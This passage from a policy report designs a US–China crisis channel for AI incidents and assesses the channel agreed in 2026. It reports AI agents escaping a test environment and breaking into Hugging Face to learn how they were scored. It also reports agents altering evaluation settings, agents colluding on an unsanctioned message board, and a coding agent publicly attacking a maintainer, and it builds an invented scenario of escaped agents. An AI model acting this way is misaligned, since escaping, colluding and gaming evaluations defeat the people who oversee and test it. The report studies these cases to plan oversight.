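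Finding a host for the channel may be harder than it sounds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, but finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for risk-reduction diplomacy with China. It describes a similar problem in Beijing. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), AI is at least a formal responsibility of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while Washington has no single equivalent.

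If several agencies share the job, a message that arrives at night can sit unanswered while they decide who should handle it. If the host agency lacks authority, its officer can read the message at once but can't order a cloud company to cut off a server. The host therefore needs a single duty desk with either legal power over companies or a direct line to someone who has it.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University prefers a military hotline. Jiang worries that one country's automated cyber defenses will respond to suspicious activity and that the other's will treat the response as an attack. Soldiers would then have to make the decisions, so they should hear the explanation first. Karson and Koh object that Beijing is especially likely to cut military contacts when relations sour. That is true, but Beijing also left the leaders' line unanswered in 1999 and 2001, so having civilians host the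 channel offers only partial protection.

The governments could also have both a military line and an AI line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to create the AI channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Someone would then have to pass information between the two lines. In the invented Halden blackout, a notice that reached only the Cyberspace Administration would be of little use if naval commanders near Taiwan were drawing their own conclusions.

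### Which incidents belong on it

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They include misuse by criminals or terrorists, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental cross-border effects. They exclude attacks that one state attributes to another and slow problems such as a model's gradual decline in quality, which would be handled elsewhere.

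There is some agreement in both countries on what the dialogue should cover. A September 2026 essay from Tsinghua CISS proposes organizing it around misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Kimmel, writing as a former American diplomat in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that unrelated quarrels wrecked earlier talks.

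The hard question is whether the channel should cover military systems. Leaving them out makes the channel easier to agree on but excludes the accidents most likely to start a war. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a separate International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement. It would set rules for how drones and other autonomous systems behave near another country's forces. Ruhl, whose fund paid for later work on the proposal at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also praised the 1972 agreement as a model. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant for CNAS to study whether the proposed agreement is feasible and another $100,000 from a partner fund for a workshop to look for flaws in it.

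The naval model does not fully fit drones. When an American admiral complained about a Soviet captain, the Soviet navy could reprimand the captain, but if a drone's software is at fault, engineers have to change it. Until they do, every other drone with that software will repeat the mistake, though one update can correct the whole fleet. CNAS (2024) lists other questions that rules for uncrewed systems would have to answer, including how an uncrewed vessel might signal how autonomous it is, whether some areas should be closed to uncrewed systems, and how states would share what they learned from accidents. Officers who know the equipment should work out these questions, which is a good reason to negotiate the rules separately from the civilian channel and not make either wait for the other.

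### When to send a notice

Even with a definition, a duty officer still has to decide whether a particular event qualifies. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed framework so far for this decision in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. It is a series of questions that leads to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

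| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the event? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude this kind of event, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3 | Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did a developer lose control? | If so, escalate without waiting for proof of harm |
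| 4 | Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | What harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale? | Levels 4 and 5 count toward escalation |
| 6 | Does containing it require international coordination? | If so, escalate a severe event; otherwise consider an alert |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Strengthens the case for a response |
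| 8 | Was it a near miss that exposed a fault others may share? | If so, alert |

The third criterion matters most in a crisis. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in these cases there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the first sign to the final harm. For example, a developer whose model weights have been stolen knows they are gone but not how the thief will use them.

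Gomez and colleagues then ran ten cases through the questions:

| Case | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualized images of people without consent, up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| Researchers found an open database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
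| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Not severe enough to escalate |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
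| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Pattern of campaigns across borders |
| A Russian-linked network seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda | Escalate | Pattern of campaigns across borders |

The same team designed the questions and judged the cases, so the results illustrate how the framework works more than they test whether it is right. The scoring was also somewhat lenient. Under the severity scale, strictly applied, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category. They scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores.

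None of the five escalated cases clearly belongs on the channel that Karson and Koh describe. Three involve states acting deliberately, one is a continuing condition with no start date, and the Grok images harmed people's dignity more than their lives or property. A test that works well for international responses in general is therefore too broad for a channel between two rivals. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened after the tests, fits the channel much better. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, so an officer would have escalated the case at the third criterion before anyone had assessed the damage.

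The tests also exposed four weaknesses in existing laws that the designer of a crisis channel could easily copy. One is that an event may not count as an incident until it causes harm. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then it is too late to pursue the thief.

Assessing events one at a time can hide how serious they are together. A single fake image looks minor, even if thousands are appearing every hour. EU rules require financial firms to group computer failures that have the same cause, and an AI crisis channel could likewise group small intrusions by AI agents that share a fault.

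Some thresholds can't be applied quickly. The EU's AI Act covers events that infringe "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and a court could take years to decide whether an event did so. SB 53 instead uses numerical thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These are clear but exclude a breach that does moderate harm to 10,000 people. The EU's financial rules use several smaller measures, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

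The last weakness is treating a continuing condition as an event. If half a million people a week show signs of distress, a trigger based on that number would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for unusual changes in the rate, much as banks track fraud losses against a normal level. That is sensible, but a change over months belongs in the standing dialogue. The mistakes to worry about in a crisis channel are waiting for harm and setting thresholds that can't be tested.

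The trigger could then be short. Each government would notify the other if an AI system is running outside its developer's control and may have reached the other country, if someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, or if the duty officer cannot rule out either event within an hour.

### The first message

Officers should fill in a form instead of composing a letter, because a form is quicker to translate and harder to read as a political statement. Here is one for the Halden incident, with invented details:

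| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | American duty officer, first notice, number 7 |
| What happened | About 300 AI agents left a test environment at Halden, a private company, and are running without its permission. Source: Halden |
| When | They left at about 22:10 UTC on Friday. Halden noticed at 11:00 on Saturday |
| Systems affected | An American cloud supplier and an electricity company in Guangdong, possibly others |
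| Is it continuing? | Yes. Halden has stopped about 200 agents |
| What is unknown | Where the other agents are, whether they caused the power cuts, whether anyone is directing them |
| Help requested | Block the server addresses on the attached list, keep all logs, name an engineer for a call at 13:30 |
| Next update | 14:30 UTC, even if nothing has changed |

The line on what is unknown protects the sender as much as it helps the receiver. If the first message says that 300 agents escaped and the true number turns out to be 900, Beijing may suspect a lie. Admitting the uncertainty in the first message makes a later correction less suspicious.

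The form leaves out how the agents escaped, what tools they used, how well the model scores on tests and which other suppliers have the same vulnerability. Beijing doesn't need these details to block the servers, and a rival could exploit them. But if the agents are exploiting a flaw in software that Chinese companies also run, those companies need to know which product to disconnect. The message can name the product and a temporary fix without including a working attack.

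It also omits any statement about intent, although Beijing would most like to read that "the United States did not order this." A duty officer at the State Department may not know about every secret operation, and one false denial could ruin the channel. Jiang suggests that a government could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Only the last is likely to be safe at half past eight on a Saturday morning in Washington. Any denial should come later, from an official senior enough to have checked that it is true.

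### Deadlines

The government sends the message above at 12:30 UTC on Saturday, 90 minutes after Halden notices. To meet that time, Halden has to tell the government within an hour, and the government has to send the form within another 30 minutes. Existing rules are mostly slower. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a California state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that companies notify a federal agency immediately, or within 24 hours at the latest.

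If Halden used the full 24 hours, and officials then took six hours to consult and one to translate, the message would leave at 18:00 on Sunday, almost 44 hours after the escape. The lights in Guangdong would have been out for much of that time, with no explanation from Washington.

A one-hour reporting deadline has some precedent. *AI Incident Reporting* describes a Chinese draft rule from December 2023 that required organizations to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour. With so little time, companies may send wrong or empty reports, or put off "discovering" an incident until they have hired a lawyer. Reporting in stages helps with the first problem. The company sends whatever it knows within an hour and a fuller account within a day, and faces no penalty for honest mistakes in the first report. To address the second problem, the hour should start when an employee first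 has reason to suspect an incident, not when management confirms it.

### Proving who sent it

Beijing has to know that the message came from Washington. Software can now imitate an official's voice well enough that a telephone call is weak proof of who is speaking, so the first notice should be written and digitally signed. The signature can show that the sender held a secret key only the American center should have. In case someone has stolen the key, the receiver can confirm the message by a second route. Both centers should keep this equipment off the ordinary internet, where an escaped AI agent might reach it.

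A signature shows who sent the message but not whether it is true. Washington can send a cryptographic hash of the logs, which offers some evidence without disclosing Halden's files. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. If investigators see the logs a month later and calculate the same hash, they know that nobody has edited them since that Saturday. Someone could still have faked the logs before the hash was sent, but faking consistent logs for 300 agents in 90 minutes would be difficult.

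### Drills and follow-up

The centers should exchange test messages at least daily, because monthly tests could miss an unreliable line. A line that fails in 22 percent of attempts would still have a 5 percent chance of passing twelve monthly tests in a row. With daily tests, a line would need a failure rate under 1 percent to have the same chance of passing every test for a year.

Governments need to practise responding to an AI incident as well as using the crisis line. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking a scenario, such as an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and asking who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers that agency would need. In the paper's pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated,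 with no substitute for any of the 12. This number is a rough guide, because the pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and had at most two people rate each. But it suggests that a drill that ends when the message arrives will miss most of what can go wrong.

Each government could run that kind of exercise alone, and they could run one together twice a year. They should time how long the message takes to reach an engineer who understands it and an official who can act on it. Some drills should fall on weekends and public holidays. No drill can show whether Beijing would respond after an incident that angered its leaders.

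After a real incident, engineers from both countries should meet within a few weeks to compare their records and correct the form or the triggers. Godek and Elmgren's dialogue includes this kind of post-incident review, which would serve the same purpose as the annual naval reviews. MacCarthy and Schonander advise sending technical experts along with senior officials, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. The review should not assign blame, because companies would then send lawyers instead of engineers.

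### Objections

AsiaOne reports that experts such as Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubt the value of the existing military hotline because Beijing has left calls unanswered. A new line will not change that habit, but a written notice, unlike an unanswered call, conveys its facts even if no reply comes. The governments can also agree in advance on an acknowledgment that means only "received", so that an officer can send it without asking for permission. Chan thinks approval from the top matters a great deal in China, so leaders should approve the acknowledgment before the first incident.

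If Beijing stayed silent, it might still block the servers on the list, because doing so protects Chinese companies. It would be much less likely to supply logs or put an engineer on the phone.

**A guilty government could use a false notice as cover.** It could attack a power grid and then report an accident. A notice should therefore reassure the receiver only to the extent that an innocent government is more likely than a guilty one to send it. Suppose Beijing thinks accident and attack are equally likely before it receives a notice. If an innocent government would send one 90 percent of the time and a guilty one 60 percent, the notice raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If the notice includes details that an innocent government would still provide 90 percent of the time but a guilty one only 15 percent, the estimate rises to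 86 percent.

The best such details are those that would undermine an attack if the attacker disclosed them. A government that hands over a complete list of its attacking servers ends its own attack. It could leave some off, but Beijing would find out when the attack continued from addresses not on the list. The agreement should also state that a notice excuses nothing and that the victim keeps whatever rights it had to respond.

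**Notices reveal weaknesses.** A rival that receives a message about escaped agents learns that an American developer has a containment problem and a capable new system, and in a close race this can make the rival hurry. When the incident has already reached Chinese computers, the notice reveals little, because Chinese investigators will find much of the information themselves. This objection to sending notices is much stronger for stolen weights, because telling Beijing that a criminal gang has copied an American frontier model might prompt its intelligence services to look for the gang. Karson and Koh include third-party theft in their scope, but Washington would probably hesitate to report such a theft. Either government might send no more than a description of the attacks to expect, without naming the model or the thieves.

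**Governments can't report incidents that companies haven't told them about.** Gomez and colleagues find that developers are usually the only ones who can see the first signs of an incident, but have the least reason to report it. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made such reporting compulsory by July 2025. California followed that September, but its reports go to a state office and still have to be passed on to the federal government.

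Ortega would fill this gap with a federal law. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument, including a near miss, would count as an incident. This definition is clever because the company must decide what would prove it wrong before it has anything to hide. However, the proposal covers only publicly available models, and the Hugging Face agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. Ortega accepts that companies could also write such cases for internal use, and a crisis channel would need them. Karson and Koh would set up the channel without waiting for these measures, because AI is advancing quickly and the setup takes time. Until a law exists, though, the American half of the channel depends on developers' goodwill.

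**AI incidents may move faster than people can talk.** If two automated defense systems each respond to the other within two seconds, they can make 2,700 responses in the 90 minutes that the Halden message takes, which is too fast for any hotline to interrupt. The computers can exchange some information directly, such as a list of addresses to block, which the receiving side can apply in seconds. Statements about intent should always come from a person, because a faulty system could send a false confession or denial.

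The more important protection is to limit what the machines may do before anyone has talked. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should have the authority to begin AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Under such a rule, automated defenses could still block traffic and disconnect their own computers at full speed, but a human would have to decide whether to strike back at a power grid. The notice would then have to arrive before that decision, which would give the duty officers minutes or hours instead of seconds.

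## Assessing the US–China AI incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government's summary of that month's summit covers the channel in one sentence, so any assessment has to rely mostly on speeches, press reports and the record of earlier talks.

### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). American officials called the discussions "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials were just as positive, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In August 2024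 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Chinese press release pointed to another round of AI talks (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024)), but the Biden administration left office without holding one.

The talks had depended on a few people. A senior director at the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society, and neither the Geneva channel nor the envoy's position continued after the change of president. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

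The election can't be the whole explanation, because the Biden administration had almost five months left in office after Sullivan's visit to Beijing. The choice of delegates may have mattered too. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that China treated the talks more as part of its relations with the United States than as technical work on AI.

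Anthropic's new model, Mythos, alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026 and revived the idea of an emergency channel, which officials quietly discussed before Trump's state visit to Beijing on May 13–15. At that summit the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

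By July, officials were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They met in New York and discussed AI as part of their trade consultations (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel in the talks before the summit, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

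Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks helped because the trade negotiators already met regularly and had their presidents' attention. But it also gave responsibility for a technical subject to officials who worked mainly on tariffs.

### The two official texts

The White House published its account late on September 25, the last day of Xi's visit, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's list of results followed the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of eight items, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are nearly identical:

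| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The difference between "SI" and "AI" is probably harmless, because both mean AI in general. But a US duty officer who took "super intelligence" literally could decide that a hacking tool running on an ordinary open-weight model was outside the channel's scope, while a Chinese counterpart would have no reason to exclude it. A shared definition would remove the problem, even if each government kept its preferred term.

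In the American text, the two countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. The channel was therefore still a plan in September, though some headlines described it as already existing.

Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Neither text links this agreement to the AI channel.

### The ten weeks since the summit

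In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan so far. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that Trump had directed the dialogue, which should help it get attention from American agencies.

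A week later, officials had still not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention the channel. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That claim is doubtful because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, the phrase does not appear in the Chinese account, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit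 Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that is a separate understanding.

The November session of the dialogue was the only commitment with a date, and it is not clear that it took place. On November 24, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session by December 5. Officials may have met quietly, or Washington may count the Shenzhen summit as the session, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. The session may also have slipped. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm, but the second round promised in 2024 slipped too.

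Trade officials are further along. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the new Board of Trade, which followed from the May summit, first met by video on November 13, and that an agricultural working group was due to follow. Even this first meeting came about six months after the summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, so both sides may prefer to start there and build trust.

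Moscow and Washington signed the agreement for their first hotline on June 20, 1963, and the link went into service ten weeks later, on August 30. They had to arrange cables and teleprinters across several countries. Ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government has announced that the AI channel is working, although a basic version would need only two offices and an encrypted connection.

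Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a broad statement on it looks unlikely. The two presidents could still settle the channel's details between themselves. The most useful announcement would name the two offices that will run it.

### How the channel measures up

A working channel needs an office at each end, an agreed scope, triggers for sending a notice, deadlines, drills, a way to review incidents and some protection from political quarrels. In the table, "absent" means that neither government has announced anything about that requirement.

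| Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named hosts | Absent | EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel |
| Scope | Unclear | Both official texts cover "incidents" without defining them; Bessent speaks of serious ones |
| Triggers | Absent | Stan notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident |
| Deadlines | Absent | Bessent wants "prompt" warnings but has given no number of hours |
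| Drills | Absent | Neither official text includes them |
| Follow-up | Unclear | The dialogue could review incidents, but neither government has said that it will |
| Insulation from politics | Unclear | Talks continued despite new chip controls, but no AI incident has tested the channel |

None of the seven items counts as agreed. The governments may have settled more in private, but one Chinese source suggests otherwise. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. The person said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. If the November session did not happen, those problems probably have yet to be discussed.

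Yuyuan Tantian's list of issues to settle overlaps heavily with the checklist. It covers which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what information they must share. It also includes what should happen to a government that fails to report, an issue the American side has not raised in public. The two sides would first need a common way of grading risks, because they can't coordinate if they disagree about what counts as a serious loss of control.

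That order makes sense for a treaty, but it could delay the channel for a year while officials argue about grades of risk. Once named, the two host offices could start exchanging test messages immediately, and their staff would soon find out which words cause confusion. The governments should therefore name the hosts first and adopt a provisional trigger that the dialogue can improve later.

The evidence on insulation from other disputes is mixed but slightly encouraging. On November 16 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. Spokesperson Mao Ning criticized exclusive groups but said the two sides were in contact about the meeting (Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The summit went ahead three days later, even though Washington had just tightened chip rules. In 2022, by contrast,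 Beijing canceled military talks over a visit to Taiwan.

But Beijing had reasons to maintain good relations in November. It was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and its trade truce with Washington runs only until January 10, 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the détente. Because the AI talks grew out of the trade talks, a collapse of the truce could end the channel too. Giving the channel its own staff and schedule would lower that risk.

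### A hypothetical test: the Hugging Face break-in

The channel did not exist in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following exercise is therefore a hypothetical account of what would have happened if the channel had been open, based only on what the two governments have agreed so far.

METR published the main independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. METR found less evidence that they wanted to steal the answers.

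Nobody had that picture on the first day. Here is a reasonable guess at who could have known what in the first few hours:

| Who | What they could have known | What they would have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own agents were the source | How many took part, and what they had copied or changed |
| Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems | Whether a person, a company or a state was responsible |
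| US government | Whatever the two companies chose to report | Any independent view of the evaluation |
| Chinese government | Possibly nothing | A reason to look |

If Hugging Face had noticed the incident first, the early hours would have gone into finding the source. An official in Washington who heard only from Hugging Face might have suspected a foreign intelligence service, perhaps China's. Washington could then have used the channel to send Beijing an angry question instead of a notice. Quick reporting by OpenAI matters a great deal because only OpenAI could have ruled out that suspicion.

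OpenAI would have had reasons to delay reporting. California sued the company over the break-in on November 16, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. A company that expects such a lawsuit will want its lawyers to approve every sentence of an early report, which makes a one-hour deadline hard to meet unless the law protects honest first reports from being used in court.

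Whether the incident would have met a trigger depends on the definition:

| Possible trigger | Would the break-in have met it? |
|---|---|
| An "SI incident" or "AI incident", as in the official texts | Nobody could tell |
| A threat to national security, as in the American proposal of September | Doubtful on the first day, because both companies were American |
| A serious incident involving a country's own models, as Bessent put it | Probably; OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot" |
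| A system outside its developer's control that may have reached the other country | Yes, unless OpenAI could quickly rule out any effect on China |

An officer could not easily have ruled out an effect on China, because Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face. Agents that could get into the platform might have altered files that people in China would later download. Under the last trigger, the American office would have had to send a notice before anyone knew whether the agents had altered any files. Under the national security trigger, officials might have spent the first day arguing about whether a break-in at a private company qualified.

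A first message could have read as follows. It is invented and leaves out anything METR learned later:

> AI agents from OpenAI, an American company, have left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face without permission. We do not know how many agents took part or whether they changed any files. We have no evidence so far that they reached computers in China. Chinese developers who publish models on Hugging Face should compare the hosted files with their own copies. We ask that you keep any relevant logs. We will send an update in four hours, even if we have learned nothing new.

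The request to compare files gives Beijing a useful step to take without revealing how the agents got in. Like the Halden notice, the message contains no claim about intent.

Perhaps the message would not have done much good. The victim was an American company, no Chinese power station went offline, and there is no sign that Beijing mistook the break-in for an attack. The main benefits would have been earlier protection for Chinese developers and practice for both offices. The downside would also have been small, since OpenAI disclosed the incident that summer anyway. That small downside makes an incident like this well suited to a first real notice.

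A second episode shows where the line between emergency notices and ordinary discussion could be drawn. According to OpenAI, on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings. These agents never left OpenAI's systems, so an emergency notice to Beijing would have been pointless. But other developers could have the same weakness, so engineers could discuss the episode at the next session of the dialogue.

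If a Chinese developer's agents had carried out a similar break-in, Beijing would probably have heard about it sooner than Washington heard about OpenAI's, because Chinese law already obliges companies to report serious incidents to the state. But Beijing might then have been slower to tell anyone else. A joint drill should test both the American side's difficulty in getting information from companies and the Chinese side's possible difficulty in sharing it.

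If the victim had been Chinese, the incident would have been a harder test, because Beijing might have interpreted the break-in as deliberate escalation, the danger that Tsinghua CISS warns of. In July, American officials would have had to find the right Chinese counterpart during the incident, and the public evidence suggests they would still have to in December.

### What people expect of the channel

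Most supporters expect little at first. Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice, and Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models before release is close to that.

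This approach could succeed even if the two governments never agree on what an incident is. Engineers can compare tests without settling any political question, and it is easier to call a counterpart at night if you have already met. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for regular talks. They wrote it as the summit ended, before either government had released its text, and reported that there was no formal AI agreement.

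Some former American officials argue that the talks also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may help win over skeptics in Washington, but it is awkward to make in public. If Beijing thinks the Americans come mainly to collect intelligence, it has good reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology, and the exchange of technical practice will suffer.

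Asia Society's analysts worry more about bureaucracy, since no American agency is clearly in charge. The collapse of the Geneva channel shows the damage this can do, because nobody outside a few offices had a duty to keep it going. The current effort depends heavily on Bessent, whose department does not test models or run an emergency desk. The Board of Trade will probably outlast him because it has regular work to do. The AI channel also needs regular work, even if only a daily test message.

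Chinese views vary more than official statements suggest. Fudan University (2026) sees promising long-term prospects for cooperation and credits the May summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. Xiao also supports practical cooperation alongside competition. State media and commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) in July were more suspicious. They thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected further American controls whatever the talks produced.

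Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint that the Chinese side was also concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The concern is fair because the channel depends on what American companies report.

The governments disagree most about where the talks should lead. At a press conference on September 28, a reporter suggested that the new mechanism reflected the narrow American focus on safety and alerts more than China's preference for broad rules. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Yuyuan Tantian likewise wants more countries to have a voice.

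Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wants the opposite. He wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He would probably see a rule that punished a government for failing to report an incident as a step in that direction. The two sides can avoid this dispute for now by making notices voluntary. Beijing would give up the consequences Yuyuan Tantian wants, and Washington would have to accept that China may keep pressing for them elsewhere.

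Other skeptics, such as Carla Freeman, point to Beijing's record of not answering calls. Neither government has so far given them much reason to expect better, but Washington is as responsible as Beijing for the missing details.

In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman offers a more useful way to judge the skeptics' case. He says the unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have led for seven years rest on "mutual interest" rather than trust, and that the wider political relationship constantly makes them harder. An incident channel can work on the same basis if the two offices begin by sharing facts that the receiver can test, such as a list of servers to block.

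## Agreements and policies that let rivals slow down

A crisis channel can limit the damage from an incident, but it doesn't give anyone more time to test a model. In the simple race model, the amount of safety a leader can afford depends on its lead, on enmity and on any minimum that both sides keep to. Rivals can try to change each of these, and the measures below run from the least demanding to the most:

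| Measure | How it works | Who has to agree | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | Developers publish, or jointly develop, ways to test and control AI | Nobody, if one side simply publishes | Makes safety cheaper; joint work may reduce enmity |
| Common tests before release | Every frontier model has to pass the same kinds of test | Governments, or all the leading developers | The minimum |
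| Conditional promises | Each developer waits if its rivals wait too | Developers close enough to overtake each other | The minimum; their leads over each other stay the same |
| Slowdown at a threshold | Everyone slows down once AI reaches a measured level | Both governments | The minimum |
| Limits on computing power | Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount | Both governments and the countries that supply chips | The minimum, or the lead if one side imposes the limit on the other |

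### Research that rivals can share

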